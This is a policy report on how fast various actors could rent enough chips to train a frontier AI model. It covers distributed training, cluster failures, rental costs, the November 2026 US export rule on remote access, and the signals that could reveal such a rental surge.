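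*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published training run over ordinary internet connections. The run pooled up to 20 participants with at least eight B200s each. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates, so communication took up about 5.5% of the time, compared with 18% in the earlier INTELLECT-1 run.

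| Run | Model size | Chips | Approximate compute (FLOP) | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 | 18% of time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | About 160 B200s | 5 × 10^23 | 5.5% of time |
| Largest model in Google's comparison with ordinary training (2026) | 9 billion | Around 1,000 TPUs | 8 × 10^21 | No clear loss in test scores |
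| GPT-6 Astra, for comparison (2026) | Undisclosed | Over 100,000 GPUs | 10^27 | Undisclosed |

Covenant-72B used about a two-thousandth as much compute as GPT-6 Astra. It did roughly as well on standard tests as Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research trained over the internet in 2025, did much worse. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%.

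Besides losing time to communication, copies that train separately learn less from each FLOP. Epoch AI cites experiments in which splitting a run among eight groups was equivalent to losing a third of the compute, and it extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as one. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also treats the less effective combining of updates as DiLoCo's main limitation. Douillard, Rush and colleagues, by contrast, found that eight groups matched ordinary training on text and image tests. But their models had at most 9 billion parameters, and scores varied by a point or two between runs, so a modest loss of efficiency could easily have gone unnoticed. It is still unknown whether the loss shrinks or grows in a trillion-parameter model.

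Epoch thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, but doubts that decentralized projects will gather enough chips this decade. That doubt applies less to surge renting, because a rich renter could pay for chips that volunteers would never contribute. The renter would also have an easier technical problem, with perhaps a dozen large, well-connected sites instead of thousands of small ones. But it would be risking hundreds of millions of dollars on a method that nobody has publicly tested above a thousandth of the necessary scale.

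A strict compute cap is much closer to what these methods have already achieved. Training Covenant-72B used about half of the 10^24 FLOP limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement.

### Reinforcement learning tolerates slow links

In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate attempts need to receive new weights periodically and send back a small amount of text. They can work with weights that are two to five updates old, so the transfer happens in the background. Each group of these chips only has to be large enough to hold the model. A model with a trillion weights needs about four machines with eight H100s each.

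The company Prime Intellect used this method in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on more than 800 scattered machines. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. If a frontier developer had the same ratio and used equal amounts of compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning, about 40% of the run's compute could be done away from the main cluster. The rest would still need a fast network, and the scattered chips would be mostly idle until pretraining had produced a usable model.

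### Testing the machines

A rented cluster can have plenty of chips and still be unfit for training. SemiAnalysis rates GPU clouds by renting clusters and spending about five days testing everything from security to network speed. For *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), the team sent providers its criteria in advance, and it believes many then delayed handing over their clusters for weeks while they prepared. Some providers installed Slurm, the standard software for scheduling jobs, for the first time about a week before the handover, and others were turning on fast networking in their cluster software for the first time. Customers told the team about "giving back" clusters because of faulty drivers, servers or networks.

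The best clouds also downloaded a 22-gigabyte software package in under 10 seconds, while many low-rated ones took more than four minutes. Nanos and colleagues see even these small delays as signs of deeper problems, and expect a provider that fails basic tests to fail at a training run of several weeks.

*ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77 providers in September 2026 and gave medals to 19, down from 37 of 84 a year earlier. The number fell partly because SemiAnalysis raised its requirements between the two editions. Still, a renter who needs many blocks of chips at once will probably have to use some providers without medals, which makes testing take longer. The ratings are also weak evidence about the largest clusters, because a test lasting a few days can't measure reliability over months at full scale.

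### Failures during the run

Even a well-tested cluster breaks down often. 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures* summarizes Meta's study of its Llama 3 training run in 2024. On 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours and one per 51,000 GPU-hours. About half came from the GPUs or their memory.

The rate per chip has hardly changed since then. Meta reported one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours while training Muse Wonder, and has since improved this to 54,000. A 90-day frontier run needs 184,000 H100e, or about 74,000 Blackwell GPUs. At one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, a cluster of that size would be interrupted about every 40 minutes.

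The chips work in step, so one failure can stop all of them. The team then restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state, and loses any work done since. With hourly checkpoints, the cluster in this example would reach the next checkpoint without a failure only about one time in five. Experienced teams save more often and write software that can continue without the broken machines. During pretraining, Meta's cluster spent over 85% of its time on useful steps, a share known as goodput.

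In simulations at Google, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that goodput depended heavily on how the software handled failures. They assumed 150,000 chips that each fail once a year on average, a rate more than five times as high as Meta's. Goodput was 72% if every failure stopped the whole run, 88% if the run could continue on fewer chips, and 98% if the chips worked in eight separate groups under DiLoCo. With 300,000 chips, goodput fell to 57% if every failure stopped the whole run.

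Nvidia's newer racks need spare chips as well. Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors* reports that Nvidia recommends running 64 of the 72 GPUs in a rack and keeping eight in reserve, so a renter who needs 74,000 working GPUs should order about 83,000. It also cites SemiAnalysis on faulty connections inside the racks, which could take hours to find and fix. CoreWeave's *Building for What's Next* puts the company's rack uptime at 99%, which would still leave around a dozen racks in an 83,000-GPU order out of service at any moment.

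### Mixed chips, data, code and people

A renter who takes whatever is available may end up with a mix of fast and slow chips, as at Colossus 1. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model on two generations of TPU. The slowest groups of chips were 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added some extra variation on purpose. Goodput was 84% when the groups waited for each other. Limiting the wait raised goodput to 100%, with similar test scores. The model had only 2 billion parameters, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive for a frontier run.

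Moving the training data is a smaller problem. Thirty trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, come to 120 terabytes. Copying them would take a little over three days at 3.4 gigabits per second, the typical speed in the ClusterMAX 2.0 tests, or two days at 6 gigabits per second. Images and video would take far longer. If the renter has to change providers in the middle of a run, a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model, including the extra values that training keeps for each weight, is perhaps 6 terabytes and would take a few hours to copy.

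Changing the type of chip can take much longer. Most training code runs on Nvidia GPUs, whereas TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips need different low-level software. *Training with Neuron*, AWS's documentation for Trainium's software kit, describes a broad set of supported models that AWS was still extending. A developer that already trains on all three types can choose among them, but one that has only used Nvidia chips would have to rewrite and retest the parts of its code that it had tuned most carefully. This might take one to three months, but that is a rough guess because few teams publish such figures. The available TPUs and Trainium chips are therefore of little use to most renters in a surge.

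Skilled people are harder to rent than chips. ClusterMAX 3.0 jokingly describes its ideal reader as a founder who dropped out of a PhD, has millions to billions of dollars to spend on computing, and has never managed a large fleet of machines. Such a customer can pay for a frontier-scale cluster but lacks the skill to keep it running. A good cloud provider can help by replacing broken machines and diagnosing network faults, but it can't supply judgement about the model itself, such as whether a jump in the error rate comes from a bad chip, bad data or a bug in the code.

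### Many small blocks

Tight connections between chips can raise their rental price. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the newest Blackwell chips had fallen 10% in a month. According to IT之家's *马斯克在线急租现成的英伟达GB300算力，专供Grok推理* (2026), Musk replied in early December that the average did not show a split in the market. He repeated a claim EconoTimes had reported on November 28, that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters cost more.

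The investor Gavin Baker puts the dividing line lower. He said companies wanted at least 1,024 GPUs at a time and could not find enough even at prices above November's, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). As an early investor in Nvidia, Baker, like Musk, benefits if buyers believe supply is short. The two claims are compatible if Baker's buyers also want fast networks.

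Fifteen blocks of 5,000 Blackwell GPUs would match the 184,000 H100e run in peak speed, but without dedicated fiber between their sites the renter would have to use a method like DiLoCo. If each eightfold increase in the number of sites multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, the renter would need about 28 blocks to get an equally good model. The blocks would be worth renting only if they cost about half as much per GPU as a connected cluster. SpaceX's reduced price for small clusters is roughly what its largest tenants pay, so the discount is far too small. A cap as strict as 10^24 FLOP would be easier to break, because a single block at 35% utilization would pass it in less than three days.

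Small blocks are more useful to a renter that also has a large site. In the same December exchange, Musk asked for running GB300s, a recent Blackwell version, to serve the Grok chatbot, so that SpaceX could use all the unrented capacity at Colossus 2 for training. He would not accept chips that had yet to be installed. The small blocks would do work that tolerates slow links, leaving the well-connected site free for training. An assessor should therefore check what else a company runs before dismissing its orders for scattered blocks as useless for training.

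### A schedule

The table assumes a 90-day run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 184,000 H100e at one site, with the chips arriving over four weeks, as they did at Colossus 1. Week 1 begins when the first chips arrive. No developer has published such a schedule, so the durations are judgements that take into account the handover delays and failure rates above.

| Step | Experienced lab | Newcomer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
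| Copy data and set up software | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 1–6 | Can start before any chips arrive |
| Receive the chips | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 1–4 | Overlaps with testing of earlier batches |
| Test machines and replace faulty ones | Weeks 1–5 | Weeks 1–10 | Overlaps with arrival and small trial runs |
| Adapt the code to the chips | No time if familiar | Weeks 1–12 | Needs only a few machines, so overlaps with testing |
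| Run trials on growing parts of the cluster | Weeks 2–5 | Weeks 7–16 | Overlaps with testing, except for the final trial on the whole cluster |
| Train the model | Weeks 6–18 | Weeks 17–35 | Later chips can join, and reinforcement learning can start from an early checkpoint |

The experienced lab finishes in about four months. It would need three weeks longer if it waited for all the chips before starting a month of testing and trials. Starting the run on the first half of the chips could cut the four months by a week or two. Almost all the remaining time is training, which only more chips or better utilization can shorten. An experienced lab that had to move to an unfamiliar type of chip would lose one to three months and much of its advantage.

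The newcomer takes about eight months. Its training phase lasts 19 weeks instead of 13 because its assumed goodput in the table is 60% instead of 85%. Google's simulations gave a range that includes 60% for large runs that stop at every failure. One serious restart halfway through would add about nine weeks. A newcomer could cut this time by hiring people who have done it before, and the first few such hires would probably help more than another 10,000 chips.

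Most of the difference disappears for a run that only has to exceed a strict compute cap. At Meta's failure rate, a cluster of 1,100 H100s would be interrupted about every two days, and a test of a week or so would catch most of its faulty machines. Even a newcomer using standard open-source training software could probably set up such a cluster in three or four weeks and pass 10^24 FLOP a month later.

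## Checking who could pay and who would be allowed to rent

Exceeding a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month would take 1,100 H100s, which cost $2 million to $3 million to rent, so price would stop almost nobody from breaking a cap that strict. A frontier run costs hundreds of times as much, and since November 2026 some customers have also needed a supplier with a US license.

### What a rented run costs

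At 35% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million H100-hours and one of 5 × 10^26 takes about 400 million. In October 2026, an H100-hour cost $2.74 in completed rentals and $3.53 in advertised offers. At those prices, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion, and a run of 10^27 FLOP costs $2.2 billion to $2.8 billion.

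Other deals from 2026 give similar or higher costs after conversion to H100e.

| Price used | Dollars per H100e-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Cost of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed H100 rentals, October | 2.74 | $220 million | $1.1 billion |
| Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX | 3.30 | $260 million | $1.3 billion |
| Advertised H100s, October | 3.53 | $280 million | $1.4 billion |
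| B200s at short notice, early December ($8.92 per GPU) | 3.57 | $280 million | $1.4 billion |
| Google's lease from SpaceX ($11.50 per GPU, if all are Blackwells) | 4.60 | $370 million | $1.8 billion |
| SpaceX's H200s for early 2027 | 5.00 | $400 million | $2.0 billion |

These prices exclude any increase caused by the surge itself. If an order for 184,000 H100e on the short-term market pushed the price up by half, the October estimate for a 5 × 10^26 run would rise to between $1.6 billion and $2.1 billion. If it more than doubled the price, the run would cost over $2.1 billion even at the lower starting price.

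Minimum terms can cost more than the premium. Renting 184,000 H100e for six months, about the firm commitment in Anthropic's first SpaceX contract, costs $2.2 billion to $2.8 billion at October prices. Large neoclouds usually want a commitment of at least a year, which costs at least $4.4 billion. After a 90-day run, the renter would recover about $1.7 billion if it could sublet the chips at half price for the remaining nine months.

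A three-year contract for this cluster would cost about $13 billion. Some sellers want 20% or more of that up front, or at least $2.6 billion, which is more than the run would cost at October prices.

Providers also have good reason to check a customer's credit. A customer that stopped paying after three months would leave a neocloud with a loan and no income to repay it. A startup that depends on its next funding round is a poor risk for a one-year contract. A government or a company with billions in cash could remove that risk by paying for the full term in advance, so credit checks would delay it much less than a startup.

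Renters pay for the weeks of testing and trials as well as for training. An experienced laboratory that filled its cluster over four weeks and finished training in week 18 would use about 495 million H100e-hours, costing $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion. A newcomer that finished in week 35 would use about a billion H100e-hours and pay $2.8 billion to $3.6 billion. It could save perhaps $1 billion by adapting its code on a few machines before renting the rest. A serious restart halfway through would add $0.8 billion to $1 billion.

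### What Chinese firms rented before the rule

Until November 2026, US export law limited who could receive an advanced chip but hardly limited who could use one over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, said in a 2009 opinion that its rules did not cover cloud computing capacity and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them legally.

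*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment six months before the rule, collects the known cases of Chinese companies getting access to Nvidia chips abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had also sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries.

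Tan notes that the size of the problem is disputed, because INF Tech had far too few chips to train a new frontier model. Its chips are equivalent to about 5,750 H100s and would need almost eight years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, although they would pass 10^24 FLOP in six days. Tencent's deal is more significant because its chips are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in three months and 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a little over 14 months.

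Tencent's price also shows how much a renter saves by not renting at short notice. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia signed contracts for five to seven years. If its contract runs for five years, Tencent pays about $1.83 per B200-hour, about a fifth of the short-notice price in early December 2026. None of the known cases was a surge, but these long reservations gave Chinese developers suppliers and experience abroad that they could have used in one.

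The US government first acted on chip purchases. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licensing, which raised doubts about whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed a license. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed that they did, although Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap in the rules. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that data centers could keep using the chips they already had.

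### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on renting, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on publication on November 19, 2026. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers covered chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of computing to entities with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 members, including China (which here includes Hong Kong), Iran and North Korea.

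The restrictions depend on where the customer is based, and the rule's text covers data centers "wherever located." The rule was meant for cases such as a data center in Japan that serves Tencent. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in embargoed countries.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. The total includes chips across linked data centers, which are connected so closely that they share work and data as one system. A frontier order of 184,000 H100e is about 240 times the threshold, and one block of 5,000 Blackwell chips is 16 times the threshold.

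The threshold is low enough to catch a frontier run but too high to enforce a strict compute cap. At 35% utilization, 760 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about six weeks. BIS wrote the threshold into export law to slow particular countries' training of advanced models. A treaty body that wanted to catch every violation of a 10^24 FLOP cap would need a lower threshold.

The rule avoids the old opinions on cloud services by regulating the hardware. Renting out a chip in Japan still isn't an export, but a change in the use or user of a chip within one foreign country is an "in-country transfer", which US law already lets BIS control. If a foreign data center starts giving a Chinese customer more than the threshold amount, its chips have changed use, and the party making the transfer must have a license, even if it had no role in the original export. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server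 doesn't exempt them.

BIS will judge applications for rental licenses case by case. On paper, this is more lenient than its policy on sales, because a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets a presumption of denial for exporting advanced chips to companies based in China, including their operations abroad. It is still unknown how many rental licenses BIS will grant.

Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt. The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. US-based companies are exempt from this second requirement if they report their shipments.

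### Data centers inside the United States

As written, the rule does not seem to stop a data center in the United States from renting chips to a Chinese company, although the phrase "wherever located" might suggest that it does. The license requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and renting out a chip already installed in the United States is none of these. An export sends an item out of the country. A reexport, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, moves an item from one foreign country to another. The Bureau's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* covers only a change of use or user "within the same foreign country".

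Other evidence supports this reading. The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around the controls through data centers in third countries. Tan, writing earlier, also concluded that BIS had few tools for data centers in the United States, because a sale to a company operating in the country is not an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent. This reading is still an inference from definitions, so an assessor with a real case should ask BIS.

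The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives had passed by May 2026, would redefine exports to include remote access. Tan supported restricting Chinese firms' access to foreign and American data centers at the same time, because restricting only foreign data centers would push the firms toward American ones.

That shift might have some benefit for an assessor. Tan thinks Chinese companies have preferred third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets it obtain information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. A Chinese surge at an American site would be legal under the export rule, but the government could collect information about it and act on other grounds.

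### The dispute over enforcement and legal reach

Supporters of controls on renting first argue that the old system was inconsistent, because a Chinese company could not buy a chip but could use the same chip remotely. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. The November rule also helps enforcers by making suppliers responsible for checking customers. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must all check for direct or indirect ownership by companies in the embargoed countries.

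The US backs the rule with the threat of cutting off future chips. A cloud company that wants Nvidia's next generation has a lot to lose from an export ban, even if no US court could ever fine it. BIS also lists import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the export control system as possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. These threats are weaker against a provider that doesn't plan to buy more American chips.

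Critics doubt that BIS can check enough customers. According to Tan, the US Government Accountability Office found the agency already stretched by checking hardware exports, so most of the work would fall on cloud companies. They would have to find out who owns each customer and, where a rule exempts some uses, what the customer is doing with the chips. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' work. The exemption for recommender systems would be similarly hard to check, because chips that rank videos can also train a language model.

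The legal objections are mostly about past deals. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about earlier data center deals "contestable". Under the old opinions, renting out computing was outside the export rules, and many providers signed multi-year contracts on that basis. A provider in Japan or Malaysia could argue that the US government is now punishing it for a lawful deal. BIS may be able to enforce the rule without winning that argument, because the stated consequence of missing the 90-day deadline is a future restriction, not a fine for past conduct.

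Foreign governments may object to US authorities regulating customers of data centers in their countries. Tan expected the friction to be worst in Southeast Asia and warned that some providers might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the checks. Chinese suppliers had very few AI chips to spare for export in 2026, so switching seems more of a problem for later years than for a surge now.

It is also uncertain how long the rule will last. BIS used a procedure that puts a rule in force before public comment, and comments are open until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster singles out the 12,000,000 threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites as points for companies to raise, so both could change. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on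 Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

Diplomacy could undo the rule faster than the comments could. When the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China responded with sweeping limits on rare earth exports, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year. Tan thinks Washington can use cloud controls as leverage only once, and some officials may prefer to trade this rule away. An assessor should check that the rule is still in force before relying on it to block a Chinese renter.

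### Four renters compared

The table applies these costs and rules to a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 184,000 H100e. The bills use October prices, with no surge premium or minimum term, and the times are measured from when the first chips arrive.

| Renter | Bill for the chips | US export license | What would slow it most | Time to a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US laboratory | $1.4–1.7 billion | Not needed | Finding chips that customers are not already using | About 4 months |
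| Well-funded newcomer | $2.8–3.6 billion | Not needed, unless its parent is in an embargoed country | Deposits and a shortage of experienced staff | About 8 months |
| Chinese firm or state body | $1.4–1.7 billion for an experienced firm | Its supplier needs one abroad, above about 760 H100s | The license, or the limited stock of chips in China | About 4 months on familiar chips, 5 to 7 on others |
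| Third-country government | $2.8–3.6 billion | Not needed to rent, but needed to import chips into five countries | A shortage of experienced staff, and pressure from Washington | About 8 months |

**A leading US laboratory** could easily pay, since the whole run would cost about a sixth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The November rule does not restrict American customers. An American laboratory could even have chips delivered to the five newly restricted countries, as long as the seller reported the shipments.

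A laboratory that already has chips could reassign them, so rented ones would matter to it mainly if inspectors were watching its usual data centers. Its most likely suppliers are Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX, all American companies, so the US government could order all of them to refuse. Without a law behind such an order, the export rules would give them no reason to refuse.

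**A well-funded newcomer** faces no legal barrier either, and Reflection's deal with SpaceX shows that a startup can get chips quickly. If Reflection rents about 18,000 Blackwell chips, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in two and a half months for less than $400 million, but 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take it a year.

To reach that point in 90 days, a newcomer would need four times as many chips and a provider willing to commit them to a company with no track record. It would probably face more questions than Musk asked Anthropic, though a rich founder can answer the financial ones by paying in advance. Hiring people who have run a large cluster before is harder, and without them the time and the bill both double.

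**A Chinese firm** could pay. Tencent's deal in Japan cost about as much as a frontier run at October prices. Large Chinese developers have trained models on Nvidia chips for years, so they would need about as long as an American laboratory. The license is the main obstacle abroad. Any new order large enough to be useful would put the supplier over the threshold, and the supplier would have to wait for BIS to decide. Contracts that began before the rule can continue without a license only until February 17, 2027.

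If BIS refuses, a Chinese renter has two main alternatives. It could rent in American data centers, which the export rules appear to allow, but a provider there may turn it away, and the US government may have other grounds for stepping in. It could also rent from Chinese companies, which owned about a million H100e at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. The run would take up almost a fifth of that stock, which is a lot for one company to rent but perhaps not for a state body that can tell cloud companies to release the chips. Some of the chips are made by Huawei, so a team used to Nvidia's would also lose time adapting its code.

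The November rule therefore makes a Chinese surge abroad much harder, and probably moves the risk to China itself. Price would matter less there, because the government could subsidize the bill or order the owners to provide the GPUs. The limit would then be the number of GPUs in China, and that limit will weaken each year as the stock grows.

**A third-country government** is the hardest renter to generalize about. Several governments already spend billions of dollars on chips for national AI projects, and a wealthy one could pay what a provider charges a new customer, including any deposit, without borrowing. The rule restricts a government from renting only if its country is on the embargo list. Unlike a private customer, a government can also order data centers on its own territory to make room.

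Washington would still have a good deal of influence over the government. The government's next chips would probably come from an American company, and if it is in one of the five restricted countries, BIS already decides whether it receives them. The listed penalties for tolerating evasion cover help for Chinese customers, not a country's own training run, so the United States would have to use ordinary trade and diplomatic measures. Those work slowly compared with a surge, though less so against a government that needs eight months.

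A government that hosted an experienced foreign laboratory would be a more serious case. With the laboratory's staff and the government's money and authority over local data centers, the run would take closer to four months than eight, which is no longer than the notice Finke recommends a country give before leaving an agreement.

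## Spotting a rental surge while it is under way

An experienced laboratory would need about 18 weeks from the arrival of the first rented chips to finish a frontier model, and a newcomer about 35. A warning helps only if it comes early enough for someone to intervene. Outsiders have to infer a surge from its effects on the market, which take time to appear and have many other causes. The cloud provider knows the customer and the size of the order from the day it signs the contract, but usually has no duty to tell anyone.

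### Signals in public view

A large buyer would probably use up the on-demand machines before prices rose much. Anyone can watch for this by asking a dozen providers every few days whether they have, say, 64 GPUs free. About 15,000 to 100,000 H100e were probably free in early December 2026, so an order in the tens of thousands could use them up within days. In March 2026 almost nothing was free, so the same check would have found no machines with or without a surge. Machines can also run out because a new model is popular or because a provider is holding back its spare machines for one long contract.

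Price indices would rise within weeks. With an elasticity of 0.3, the order for 184,000 H100e in the earlier example raised the price by about 55%, and an order for 100,000 would raise it by about 15%. A 15% rise might stand out in a calm month, but even a 55% rise would have been hard to pick out in the spring of 2026, when the B200's rent more than doubled in six weeks without any known surge. Deals that bypass the open market may not move an index at all. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, for example, took chips that SpaceX had kept for itself, so it didn't reduce the supply available to other renters.

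A provider can also free up chips by refusing to renew leases. If a surge took 50,000 H100e from tenants with 500 each, a hundred companies would need new chips within a month or two, and some would complain publicly. But customers also lose chips for ordinary reasons, such as when a provider wants them for its own laboratory.

Brokers may hear of an order before anyone signs it, because a buyer in a hurry asks several of them at once. Their accounts tend to overstate demand, though, because three brokers with the same inquiry can look like three buyers, and many inquiries never lead to a deal. Brokers also have clients to protect, so an assessor would need established relationships with some brokers before the surge began.

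Company filings are more reliable but slow. If a provider reports about six weeks after the end of each quarter, a deal signed at the start of a quarter appears about 19 weeks later, by which time an experienced laboratory has finished training. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a customer brings in at least a tenth of its revenue, but not to name the customer. SpaceX's "Customer B" came to light this way. A run costing $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion would be far below a tenth of revenue at Amazon or Microsoft. Private companies may not publish accounts.

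Press reports can appear at any time because they depend on someone deciding to talk. Anthropic announced its first SpaceX deal immediately, but most terms of the later expansion took months to become public. Reporters also hear about negotiations that never lead to a contract.

The delays and sizes in the table are judgements based on the market of late 2026.

| Signal | Delay after the order | Smallest surge likely to show | Innocent events that look the same |
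|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand availability | Days | 15,000–100,000 H100e, if that many were free | A popular new model, or one long contract |
| Daily price indices | 1–4 weeks | About 100,000 H100e in a calm market | Model releases, late chip deliveries |
| Displaced customers | 2–8 weeks | About 50,000 H100e | A provider moving chips to its own laboratory |
| Brokers | Days, sometimes before signing | A few thousand connected GPUs | Buyers comparing prices |
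| Company filings | 6–19 weeks | A tenth of the provider's revenue | A large inference customer |
| Press | Days to never | Any size, if someone talks | Talks that fail |

Comparing shortages of small and large clusters helps a little. Inference customers can use small blocks of chips, so a wave of new chatbot users should tighten the market for small clusters as well as large ones. A shortage of only large, tightly connected clusters points more towards training. But Musk described that pattern in late November 2026, and the likely cause was ordinary frontier developers preparing their next models. Public signals can therefore suggest that somebody is collecting training chips, but they rarely identify the buyer and can't establish that the run would break a rule.

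### Why satellite images and power data miss a change of tenant

Satellite images work well for finding new data centers because construction is large and slow. Analysts can watch crews clear land and install cooling units and substations, often months before the first chip runs. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that nobody can hide a frontier-scale site, because its buildings and power consumption are too large.

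However, the images don't show who is using the machines. When one company takes over another's chips, the roofs, chillers and power lines stay the same. Epoch AI found no major change at Colossus 1 around the time Anthropic started using it.

Power data has much the same limit. A chip at full load draws about as much power for one customer as for another, so a site that was already busy uses a similar amount of electricity after a new customer takes over. A partly idle site would show a clear rise, but newly installed chips could equally cause one. Training keeps chips steadily busy while demand for inference varies over the day, so a grid operator might notice flatter power use. But providers also flatten it by filling quiet hours with other work, and outsiders rarely have readings for a single site.

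*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images and other open-source information as supplements that are less robust than its main methods. For rentals, the images are most useful before a surge, when an assessor can use them to list the sites large enough for a frontier run and identify which companies to ask about new tenants.

### What the provider already knows

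In March 2024, when an executive order still required US developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments use cloud companies somewhat as they use banks, which keep records, verify who their customers are, report suspicious payments and can freeze accounts. Cloud companies could do the equivalent for large AI customers. Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers, and found that providers already collect most of the data this would require, for billing and maintenance.

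| Record | When the provider has it | What it shows in a surge | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment details | Before handing over the chips | Who is ordering and who pays | Who really controls the customer |
| Number of chips and length of contract | At signing | Whether a frontier run is possible | Whether the customer wants to train or serve users |
| Chip-hours | Continuously | An upper limit on the FLOP so far | How hard the chips worked |
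| Power draw and traffic between machines | Within days of the start of training | Whether the pattern looks like training | Whether one run or several are under way |
| Code and data | Never, by design | – | What the model is |

Contract size is the earliest useful record. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. That number seems too high for a screening threshold. Using the H100's 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, the same run at the same utilization needs only about 38,000, so a provider that checked only orders above 60,000 could miss a competent renter.

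Providers can use chip-hours for what Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The simplest method is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed and the rental time. For 184,000 H100s over 90 days, that gives 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, almost three times what the chips would perform at 35% utilization. Measuring how busy each chip is would narrow the gap, but only some providers do this. Because customers can hardly falsify billing records, the simple estimate is still a dependable upper limit.

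Power and network records help distinguish training from inference. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier run to keep tens of thousands of accelerators steadily busy, with regular traffic among them and little to or from the internet. In experiments on more than 3,000 jobs, software sorted AI jobs by type of model with 95% accuracy, but researchers ran most of those jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer. They therefore propose asking customers to declare their purpose, checking the declaration against the measurements, and investigating doubtful cases.

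Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about power readings when the customer is a determined state, and they think classification would work better if inspectors got temporary access to the code. Reinforcement learning is also hard to classify because it resembles ordinary inference.

### Detecting a run that a customer has split up

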